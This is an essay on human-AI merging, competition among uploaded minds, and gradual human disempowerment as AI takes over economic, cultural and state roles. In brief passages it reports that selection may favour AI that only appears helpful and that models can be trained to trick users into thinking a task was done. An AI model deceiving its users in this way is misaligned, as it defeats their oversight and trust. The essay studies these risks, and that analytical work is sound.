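If joining a machine changed someone enough, that person might no longer exist to have values. Chalmers considers this possibility through the case of Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, no biological brain tissue is left.

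Dave behaves the same throughout, so Chalmers asks what could happen to his consciousness. If it vanished at a single step, one tiny part, perhaps one neuron, would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, Dave would insist that nothing had changed even as his experience faded. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain. He argues similarly about identity. If replacing 1% of his brain doesn't turn Dave into somebody else, and the same is true every month, then he is still the same person at the end.

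An opponent can call this a slippery slope argument and say that Dave might survive to a smaller and smaller degree. Philosophers are divided on what survival requires. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% leaned towards the view that a person continues as long as their psychology does, and 17% towards the view that the body or brain must continue. Asked about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds an exact copy from new matter, 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death.

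Dave keeps his values because each circuit copies the tissue it replaces, but someone who joins a more capable machine does so to think differently. Chalmers believes that a person could survive this change too, if it were gradual and each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. But if someone loses 2% of their remaining original memories, aims and values each month, they will have 9% left after ten years, even though hardly anyone will notice the change from one month to the next.

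### What matters in survival

The English philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined surgeons putting each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the original person's memories and character. The original can't be identical to both, since they are two people. Yet it would be odd to call this as bad as death, when the person would have counted as surviving if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, such as continuing memories, intentions and traits, which can be stronger or weaker.

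This makes some questions about merging easier, because nobody would have to decide whether the merged Albob was Albert or Bob, only how much of each had carried over. It also explains what is troubling about the ten years of small changes. Each month overlaps with the next, but very little directly connects the first month to the last, and Parfit held that direct connections matter more than an unbroken chain of overlaps.

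The American philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI may end their own lives without realising it. Many enthusiasts, including Kurzweil, hold that a person is a pattern of information and that the material carrying it is unimportant. But a radical enhancement changes the pattern, so by their own theory it could destroy the person, and they have no principled way to say how much change is too much. If a person is a particular living brain, replacing that brain ends the person, no matter how accurate the copy is. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness at all. If they can't, someone who replaced the part of their brain that consciousness depends on would leave behind a capable machine that felt nothing.

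Her argument gives people reason to hesitate, but doesn't prove that a merger would be fatal. It is also weaker against additions than against replacements, since someone who connects a healthy brain to something else still has the brain. Parfit might answer that survival is a matter of degree, with no line to find, though that wouldn't comfort someone who expects only 9% of their old self to remain in ten years.

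### Growth and corruption

Growing up changes people's values too. A five-year-old might be appalled if she could see her life at forty, yet nobody thinks the adult has corrupted her. Societies change in the same way. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Robin Hanson's observation that the values of older and younger generations have often conflicted, and they allow that a future civilisation with different enjoyments from ours might be no worse. Blake, in *Technological Transcendence*, asks whether someone can rationally choose to become a different sort of being. People who decide to have children already face a mild version of this choice, because parenthood may change what they care about in ways they can't foresee.

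Requiring the earlier self's approval is too strict, since a five-year-old could then refuse to grow up and a patient with anorexia could refuse to recover. The later self's approval is too easy to get, for the reasons given above. *Becoming more oneself?*, which describes the experiences of 18 patients who received brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses how hard it is even to define a personality change in people with a psychiatric illness, since the doctor has no healthy version of the patient to use for comparison.

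Asking how the change came about seems more promising. Someone who gives up meat after reading about farms can say what persuaded them, and could have read the farmers' reply. This resembles Sandberg's point that modern values came from an argument that people of the past could have joined. Those who wrote with the biased AI couldn't have explained what changed their views, because they didn't know their views had changed. It also makes sense to ask who gains from the change. If users of a brain implant came to care less about privacy and more about upgrades, their new values would deserve suspicion even if they held them sincerely.

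Ordinary upbringing doesn't fully pass these tests. Children pick up most of their values by imitation, without weighing reasons, and parents benefit from obedience. But friends, teachers, books and other people's parents also influence children in different directions, and in time children leave home. A single AI system connected to everyone would influence everyone in the same direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that if many people use the same biased model as a writing aid, a whole population's position could shift.

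Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Someone about to accept an exocortex could similarly give a trusted friend the power to have it disconnected. But the nobleman might be right to change his mind later, in which case his wife would be enforcing a mistake. The friend would also have to stay unconnected to judge independently, and might lose their job as a result.

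## What competition would do to combined minds

Nobody would have to force people to connect to machines if those who refused lost their jobs. If enough people faced that choice, competition could remove values that almost everyone wanted to keep.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of farming as a precedent. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably have rejected this change, but no one was in a position to choose for humanity.

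*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that competition could have a similar effect with AI by encouraging societies to hand over one function after another until they have lost something important.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worked out where such a process might lead once people can upload their minds.

In one scenario, engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts finds it cheaper to rent a specialist arithmetic module than to keep its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an "executive" module that scans its goals and runs its life accordingly. Each purchase saves resources and serves the goals the upload has at the time. More efficient rivals gradually outcompete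 uploads that insist on doing their own thinking.

Bostrom fears that nobody conscious would be left. A module might not feel anything, and nor might a vast colony of them, just as most people assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff. The result could be "an uninhabited society" that is richer and cleverer than any today. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological people, provided the machines are conscious and their lives go well.

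The scenario assumes that uploading works, that modules from different minds can cooperate, and that assembled modules outperform a whole human mind. Bostrom suspects that human minds may be the best design only for something built from neurons. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them, the most efficient unit may be much smaller or larger than a person, leaving no niche for human-like minds. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that minds willing to merge with others might gain a similar advantage, until few distinct individuals remained.

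In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what they enjoy. People like jokes, games, love, art and parenting because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In the future, the minds that multiply fastest might be those that work nonstop on drab tasks "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the process with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus on a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because the rest only slowed down copying. Minds in an economy would have to do much more than the RNA did, so they would probably lose less, but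 they might still lose the parts that people value.

Evolution has so far led to more intelligence and richer lives, but Bostrom argues that this record is weak evidence for optimism about the future. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to study the question would live on one of the others and see a history of success. He doesn't predict either scenario, and says we have no strong reason to think that competition would or wouldn't lead to them by default.

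### Losing 2% a round

A small difference in efficiency would be enough. Suppose a mind keeps its own functions while its rivals outsource theirs, and each round of earning and reinvesting leaves it 2% smaller relative to them than it was before. After *n* rounds, its relative size is

0.98ⁿ

times what it was at the start. That comes to 82% after 10 rounds, 36% after 50, 13% after 100 and 1.8% after 200.

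How bad this is for the mind depends on whether the economy is growing. If its rivals grow by 5% a round, it grows by 2.9% (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029). After 200 rounds it is about 300 times its original size, while they are about 17,000 times theirs. But if total resources are fixed, and the mind and its rivals begin with half each, after 200 rounds the mind has 3.5% of what it started with. If it needs 5% of its starting resources to keep running, it will have died before then.

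Bostrom would call even the first outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly about the minds that already exist might be satisfied if those minds grew 300-fold.

The calculation assumes that the gap never closes and that both sides keep reinvesting. It also assumes that nobody steals from the slower mind or protects it, and that the slower mind never starts outsourcing. Two hundred human generations would take about 6,000 years, and few economic advantages last that long. But uploads that copied themselves daily would complete 200 rounds in under seven months.

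### Copies that accept deletion

A population's values can also change without anyone changing their mind. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) shows this with the example of contract lawyers. Suppose running an uploaded lawyer costs $5 an hour. A thousand lawyers would agree to be copied only if the copies could earn $100 an hour, but one finds life worth living on $6. She keeps making copies until the wage falls to about $6. The others still want the same things, but nearly all contract lawyers are now copies of her.

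Such copies would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hanson expects selection to favour whatever earns a family of copies the most in the long run, since money buys more copies. The families would drop "frills" that didn't make them more productive. Raising children would be a bad investment, because a copied adult can start work at once. Selection would also favour minds that saw deletion as hardly worse than forgetting a drunken party, since they could take profitable risks that other minds would refuse. Lenders could speed this up by seeking out capable people with unusually pliable values.

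At first, the selection might be closer to breeding, because humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, as a reply to Hanson on Econlib (2016) points out. The reply predicts that most copies would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) considers slavery possible but not very profitable, because free copies would already be working for little more than the cost of running them. The copies he describes typically work about 12 hours a day, and most exist only to do one short task, but they don't suffer hunger or sickness, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds.

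Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour close-knit groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy before it got tired, which he thinks might increase output severalfold. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. In both cases, copies that wanted to survive would resist being deleted.

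War would make the difference clearer. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a catastrophe, but a group that deletes and replaces its members every day could rebuild itself on captured hardware after such losses.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property, contracts and trade would provide most of these gains more cheaply. A mind could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He also expects shared values to become harder to maintain as groups grow. If a group keeps making new copies from one saved mind, it loses what the other copies learned. A mind chosen for its average performance across jobs may also do each job worse than a specialist.

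Hanson has the better case on how large these groups would get, since teams share values more closely than nations do. But he concedes that selection would somewhat favor minds that calmly accept such deals. The two disagree mainly about how much loyalty to the group would be needed to survive selection, and much less about whether copies would come to accept being deleted.

### Changing what is rewarded

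Bostrom doubts that people could prevent ruthless competitors from appearing. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and others might become willing to as they learned or added new abilities. He proposes changing what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay conscious and keep their pastimes. In the 2% example, taking 2% of the rivals' holdings each round would eliminate the gap.

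A single country couldn't keep this up. If it slowed its most efficient minds by 2% a round and its neighbour didn't, it would fall behind, just as the hobbyist did. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, which would have no outside rivals, could control evolution for long. The singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code that everyone enforced. It could allow a lot of variety and tolerate unconscious robots, as long as the robots didn't displace the minds it was protecting.

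He admits that the remedy could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Shulman shows how such a regime could staff its police and army with billions of copies of one loyal mind and replace each with a fresh copy before its opinions changed. The same method could protect a liberal constitution, but it would also preserve the regime's mistakes. A singleton founded in 1700 that worked this way might still be protecting slavery.

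Stopping early might not be safe either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models people and AI evolving together, finds that human control can make AI helpful but that the helpfulness may fade after control ends. When people judge AI imperfectly, selection in the model can also favour AI that only appears helpful. If real societies behave like the model, a singleton couldn't safely set up good incentives and then dissolve itself unless people kept rewarding helpful AI afterwards. Sotala expects every attempt at a singleton to fail.

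### Display and whole minds

Some of what people value might survive because it takes a lot of energy and resources. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens can use it to judge which males are fit. Music, wit and poetry may have begun partly as similar displays, and future minds might also need to show off their abilities.

Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays exist to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. Evidence that is easier to produce may also replace display, much as lenders now look at bank statements more than at expensive watches, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly. Finally, a costly display isn't necessarily worth having. The Kwakiutl of north-western America, for example, held ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

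Human-sized bundles of skills might survive because the skills within them work well together. A language module may need to fit a particular reasoning module so closely that swapping in one from another mind makes both work worse. Bostrom allows for this, and Hanson's account of copied brains depends on it. Hanson assumes that brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully beyond small tweaks, so even heavily copied workers will remain recognisably human. But this would protect human minds only until engineers learned to take brains apart or build something better from scratch, which is when Hanson expected the age of copied brains to end.

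Consciousness may be harder to remove than love or play. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that any intelligent agent able to reflect on itself might be conscious. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to rely on this suggestion. If it is right, Bostrom's most efficient society would still have conscious inhabitants, though their lives might be miserable.

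### Property and patience

Slower minds could also survive by owning assets, as in Hanson's proposal that humanity retire. If people who never uploaded held shares in the new economy, their descendants could grow richer even as their fraction of the total shrank. Hanson calls this leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Such people could still gain from trade because of comparative advantage, but someone has to enforce their property rights. Bostrom worries that powerful competitors would rob them, openly or by getting governments to pass favourable laws. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space, which the fastest competitors would claim first. And if people want conscious minds to exist in the distant future, each has a reason to let others pay for it.

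A more ambitious plan is to compete now and enjoy the results later. *Should we expect the future to be good* sets out the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that people who care most about the future will have a disproportionate effect on it, because each generation creates the next according to its own values. On this view, a mind that loved music could work as hard as any rival, save everything, and build concert halls once it was safe. Carlsmith says the plan fails if some competitors have an advantage that the music lover can't copy. His example is a "locust" that values growth itself and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The music lover can't do the same without destroying the resources she wants to use for music.

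It may never be safe to stop working while rivals remain, and someone who has put off music for a thousand years may no longer care about it.

### Coordination without a singleton

Assadi thinks three things could stop unwanted competition: a world government, strong agreements between independent powers, or weapons and defences that let each community live as it liked without fear of conquest. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, the chance that humanity won't choose its future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone puts the chance of having no world government at 50%, the chance of also having no strong agreements, if so, at 60%, and the chance of having no strong defence, if both are missing, at 50%. The minimum is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. To get it below 1%, they would have to be about 80% confident of each safeguard, even if the others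 had failed.

Agreements sometimes work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots, and moving along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

Those agreements were about things that people could monitor fairly easily. Hanson points out that people could copy uploads in secret, perhaps hiding them with encryption. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, whose messages would be short and public so that they couldn't leak secrets. Even good inspection would help only if everyone would rather avoid the race. In Carlsmith's comparison, two countries that would both like smaller armies can make a deal, but a rival that loves weapons has nothing to gain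 from one.

Strong defences would protect people even from a rival like that. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter thought defenders were about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and estimated that ignoring the locusts would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about warfare nobody has seen. He concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, despite the dangers of control.

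### Biological people with AI modules

Much of this argument depends on uploading, because engineers can't copy a living brain or rent out its language centre. But competition could still affect someone who kept their brain and bought AI modules to work alongside it.

| Step | Uploaded mind | Biological person with AI modules |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing skills and decisions | Possible | Possible |
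| Removing abilities no longer used | Deletes them to save computing costs | Keeps the brain, though skills may fade |
| Losing consciousness | Possible if no conscious part remains | Outsourcing alone wouldn't cause it |
| Multiplying by copying | Copies the whole mind | Copies only the AI |
| Falling wages | Towards the cost of running a copy | Possibly below the cost of food |
| Losing play and love | Selection can change inherited values quickly | Mostly through pressure on working lives |

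The reply about human-sized bundles is weaker for biological people. An AI module doesn't need to fit into the brain, because the person can hand over a whole task to it and leave the brain as it was.

Shulman's argument about loyal groups applies to AI even if uploading never works. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman applied it to intelligent programs in general, since any program that can do human work is easy to copy. A firm could therefore combine a few people, who can't be copied, with millions of cooperating AI copies.

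*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic about AI's motives. It argues that people select AI for being useful and agreeable to its users, so AI has no reason to develop a desire to dominate them. That may well hold while customers choose which AI to keep. But Bostrom's outsourcing scenario doesn't require a hostile module, because owners would most easily trust another decision to an executive module that always did what they wanted.

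Suppose two shop owners use AI to run their businesses. One lets it set every price, while the other spends an hour a day talking to customers and choosing what to stock. If that hour reduces her growth by 2% each round, she falls behind just as the uploaded hobbyist did. She may eventually hand over the decisions too, sell the shop, or accept a smaller business because she likes the conversations. She remains conscious whatever she chooses, and may even enjoy her evenings more. But as more trade goes to AI-run shops, her choices have less effect on what people in the town can buy.

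## Dependence on institutions that no longer need people

The shop owner who keeps her hour of conversation loses influence over her town without anyone taking it from her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that humanity could lose influence in much the same way, as AI takes over people's roles in the economy, culture and the state. They call this gradual disempowerment because it would happen slowly, without a sudden takeover. People who once did the work of these institutions would end up living under decisions that their thinking no longer affects.

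### How people could lose influence

People control large institutions partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, a firm needs workers, and a song spreads only if people sing it. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance often keeps institutions in line with what people want.

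A government that cared nothing for its citizens would still spend $10,000 on a child's schooling if the educated adult later paid $15,000 more in tax. If AI did most of the work and the schooling brought in only $1,000 more in tax, the same government would lose $9,000 on every child it educated. A government that cared about children would still pay, but the children would now depend on its goodwill.

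AI removes the need for people one role at a time, and each replacement can benefit whoever makes it. Institutions may then drift further from people's interests. Many already serve those interests imperfectly, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make this worse by pursuing the same faulty goals more effectively. For example, a news site may already gain from making its readers angry, and replacing its editor with software that chooses stories for clicks removes someone who could object to the result or resign.

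Normally one institution can correct another. Voters can regulate a bad company, and newspapers can expose a bad government. But economic power influences culture and politics, and culture influences how people vote and shop, so drift in one can weaken the others. If AI-run companies paid most of a country's taxes, ministers would listen to them more. If the same companies also produced most of what people watched, voters might see nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself.

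Competition drives much but not all of this. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 post on research projects, Raymond Douglas, a lead author of the paper, warns against reducing the problem to competition. Technology can also make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do. Even in a singleton with no outside rivals, officials would build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes.

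### Why states have looked after people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and another of the paper's authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He said countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies.

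He expects the first effects of AI to be pleasant. Goods and services get much cheaper, and people may live for a long time in what he calls luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes once that economy has doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce again. The government might then think it "criminally decadent" to let a family keep an acre that could support millions of artificial minds.

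People could lose their political freedom sooner. Duvenaud thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had no job and plenty of time to protest, a state that tolerated all their protests might collapse. Governments now have to let people move freely so they can get to work, but that reason for tolerance would also disappear.

Duvenaud estimates a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though this includes faster disasters. He admits he has no conclusive explanation of why people couldn't keep collecting a small income from the machines forever.

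History only partly supports the idea that institutions treat people well because they need their work. Slave owners needed their slaves' work and treated them terribly. Governments also pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, so people can be treated well without being needed. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and no country has tried putting nearly everyone in the pensioners' position.

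### The comparison with oil

The nearest thing to such a country is a state that lives on oil. Political scientists call a state a "rentier state" if it gets most of its money from a source like this rather than from taxing its people's work. Its rulers have less reason to bargain with taxpayers over how they spend it. Several monarchies on the Persian Gulf give their citizens generous services but no power to replace their rulers. The title of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* plays on the "resource curse" of oil. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarizes its claim as being that states and companies that don't need people won't care about them.

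Norway is the usual counterexample, and Douglas lists it among the cases he wants studied. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they predate it. But most Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their government continued to depend on them.

AI could also be worse than oil because it could replace police and soldiers. An oil-rich ruler still has to pay people to do these jobs, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. But AI could be harder for one person to seize than an oil field, which can't move, because it could have many owners in many countries.

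### Optional autonomy

Sandberg raises the problem that individual autonomy may become optional rather than essential for material welfare, even if AI-run institutions treat people well. Markets depend on people making their own choices, and courts depend on people bringing complaints. A society that raised its children to be unable to decide anything would soon be poor, so schools and governments have a practical reason to teach children to run their own lives. If AI did the coordinating, that reason would disappear. Autonomy might then become a hobby for those who can afford it, as horse riding did once people no longer needed horses for transport.

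Sandberg asks whether people can have the benefits of much better coordination "without losing a liveable niche for humanity". One can imagine a safe, rich town where AI settles disputes before the neighbours notice them and finds everyone a suitable home and pleasant friends, but where people have almost nothing to do that matters to anyone else. A resident could open a café, but the AI already supplies all the coffee anyone wants, so no one needs it to succeed.

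Many people might like living with institutions that no longer need them. Plenty of retired people are happy even though nobody needs their work, and people still run marathons even though cars are faster. The danger is greater if people who stop running their own lives lose the ability to do it, because they would then be unable to start again when they wanted to.

### What doctors lost

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those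 performed without AI in the three months after.

The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures.

The procedures were not randomly assigned, so the doctors may not have become worse. The patients they examined without AI may have differed in the later period, or detection may have varied with the season. The review treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

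Other colonoscopy research is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". AI might teach beginners what to look for and still make experts less attentive. It also isn't certain how much AI helps while it is switched on. Randomised trials found that it increased detection, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* points out that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this.

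Collins finds little good research on skills lost to the latest AI and turns to older work on automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work gives people less practice for the exceptions they still have to handle. The officers in the imaginary benefits office, who saw only the 200 hardest claims a month, would have this problem. Collins also lists a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none.

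### From a clinic to a civilisation

A loss of skill does little harm if the AI is nearly always available. If the Polish doctors had to work without it in 1% of colonoscopies, a 6-point fall in their unaided detection rate would mean about six fewer detections in every 10,000 procedures. The AI would make up for that if it raised detection by even a tenth of a percentage point in the other 99%, so on these numbers a hospital should accept the loss of skill.

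A whole society could accept many such losses too, as long as someone kept each skill. Very few people can build a wooden ship, and nobody else suffers for it. But this assumes that breakdowns are rare and local. If every hospital rented its AI from one company, a single dispute could leave them all without it for months, and the company would know this when it set its prices. Lost skill could therefore weaken a society's bargaining position even if the AI never failed.

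The loss is harder to reverse when it affects how new doctors are trained. The 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas by themselves and could presumably relearn how. Their successors might never learn, and after a generation nobody would be left to teach the skill.

The skills that matter most for gradual disempowerment include noticing that an institution has gone wrong, arguing about it and organising other people. These are also unlike spotting a growth on a screen. Collins lists a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found patterns that undermined users' autonomy and signs that the potential for this was increasing. That study is more relevant than the colonoscopy evidence, but it measured conversations rather than what people could still do afterwards. Nobody has shown that relying on AI makes a population worse at governing itself.

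### Augmentation as a remedy

Making people more capable seems an obvious answer if they lose influence because machines replace them. Douglas includes "some kinds of human augmentation" among the technologies that might help people manage civilisation better, along with AI mediators and ways of proving that a system is neutral. He also wants companies to build more AI that works with people instead of replacing them. One method would be to score models on how well a person does with their help. He admits that such AI is harder to build, because it is easier to train a model to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted than to train it to ask questions at the right moments.

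Douglas is most interested in the period when AI is better than people but people with AI are better still. He wants to lengthen it by augmenting people sooner and keeping them useful for longer. In chess that period lasted over a decade, and a society might get a lot done in ten years.

A commenter on the post objected that full automation would arrive soon afterwards anyway. Making AI more useful to people would also attract more investment, which could bring full automation closer. Douglas agreed that full automation was probably the eventual default. By his account, then, augmentation gives other remedies time to work. Merging would have the same limit, since a person wired into a system has bargaining power only while the system would do worse without them.

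### AI that works for people

Critics of the paper hope that AI could defend people's interests after their labour stops being worth anything, as a good lawyer can for someone without a job. Douglas compares one version of this hope to investing in an index fund. People with loyal AI might keep up with the economy without understanding it, just as savers can share in companies' growth without understanding the companies.

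For this to work, people must start with a fair share of AI and money, and loyalty to people must not be a handicap. It would be a handicap for anyone who wanted to use land as a garden while rivals filled theirs with computers. Duvenaud adds that people living on a fixed pool of government benefits would compete with each other, like "a bunch of baby birds cheeping" for the same food, with each loyal AI trying to get its owner a bigger share. But loyal AIs could also bargain for their owners, and Douglas thinks perfectly frictionless trade between them would greatly weaken many of the dangers, though not all.

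Another objection is that total wealth may grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. If people begin with all the income, the economy grows by 20% a year and their share falls by 10% a year, their income still grows by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). After 50 years, their income is 47 times as large, though it is only half a percent of an economy that has grown 9,100-fold. That income would buy an enormous amount of anything machines can make, but if land prices rose in line with the economy, it would buy only half a percent as much land as before. This is an example of Duvenaud's scarcity problem, which makes protecting a few basic resources more important than protecting income in general.

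### Depending on things nobody understands

People can benefit from systems they don't understand. They already rely on power grids, banks and drugs that they couldn't explain, and mostly do well out of them. Shareholders know little about their companies' daily operations and still collect the profits.

People are protected today because the institutions they depend on also need them, and because somebody understands each part of those institutions. A power company needs its customers' money, and its engineers can explain a blackout to a regulator. If AI ran the grid, it could still need customers' money even though nobody could explain a blackout, which might be tolerable. If its main customers were also machines, households would lose both protections.

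### Owners and voters

Wiblin raised the objection to Duvenaud that if people own all the AI, the profits will flow back to them and they will end up richer than ever. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings similarly went from having absolute power to being figureheads.

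These examples are better evidence that owners can lose power than that they end up badly off. Duvenaud himself says the aristocrats became only a little poorer in absolute terms, and a figurehead king may still have palaces. These aristocrats and kings also lost power to other people, who could use most of the same laws and wanted many of the same things.

Ownership could also protect only a few people. If a small group kept control of the AI companies, some humans would still be in control, but most people would be as powerless as if none were.

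In at least one case, people have kept political power through their votes after they stopped being economically useful. British pensioners have kept the triple lock, a rule that raises the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the rule is a terrible idea, but voters love it. Votes can force a government to share wealth that the voters did nothing to produce, as long as the government still has to obey election results.

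### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios hardly react. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it. He also argues that technology doesn't develop by itself, borrowing the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

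People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly start mass movements and political conflict long before anyone lost control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and he expects more branches and reversals in the future than a steady loss of control would allow.

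Jedlička is right that a slide with no resistance is unlikely, but Duvenaud also expects resistance. He predicts that every party will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, and that competition will force each to break its promise once in office. The timing of resistance therefore matters a great deal, because a general strike is powerful while people do most of the work but nearly useless after machines have taken over. Conflict can also end badly for those who start it, so the future Jedlička describes may be less predictable than a gradual decline but no safer.

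### Cowen's slower transition

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) described a future in which people are too busy to feel useless. He thinks they will have to rebuild every human institution, and that this will be the most ambitious thing humanity has ever done. He also expects it to be slow. The United States took 40 years to make full use of electricity, and although Cowen expects AI to take less time, he thinks people who predict a year or two are very wrong.

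Cowen expects plenty of jobs for people, such as gathering data for AI, taking part in experiments, and traveling abroad to help other countries adopt AI in ways they can accept. A Peruvian ministry, for example, may want to hear from a human even if AI could give better advice. He expects governments to clash and cooperate with AI rather than simply absorb it. He thinks the question of who is in charge will never be settled, since governments can threaten AI companies but can't do without them. He also expects people to argue about where legitimate authority lies, and he doesn't think they will leave that argument to AI, even if AI is better at it.

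He is not entirely calm, though. He compares the task to rebuilding Buffalo, New York, where he finds the older buildings gorgeous and the post-war ones horrible. He said people should be agnostic about how a change this big will turn out, and that an agnostic ought to be worried because things are fairly good now.

Cowen gives good reasons to expect people to keep bargaining power for decades, but fewer reasons to expect it to last beyond that. People could still be gradually disempowered during a slow transition. Some of the jobs he describes also carry little influence, since a volunteer in a drug trial, for example, is needed but doesn't choose which drugs to test.

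A slow handover could also be hard to notice, because it can happen one task at a time. Letting AI drive a car is clearly different from letting it govern society, but the distinction is less clear at the benefits office. Software that decides 10,000 claims a month under rules it drafted is doing a large part of governing, even though each decision is only a task. The head of an AI company could sincerely oppose handing society over to AI and still sell the tools that do it.

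### Leaving, coping, owning and refusing

*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that accepts the argument, calls all the known remedies horrible. Some more modest safeguards might still help people who depend on AI-run institutions.

The ability to leave lets people escape bad treatment, and the threat of leaving makes institutions treat them better. The threat works only if their departure would hurt the institution, so it is likely to fail first. Escape can remain possible for longer, but people need somewhere to go. Leaving one provider is pointless if every other provider uses the same AI, and a community that gives up AI altogether still needs land. Duvenaud fears others will come to see that use of land as a waste.

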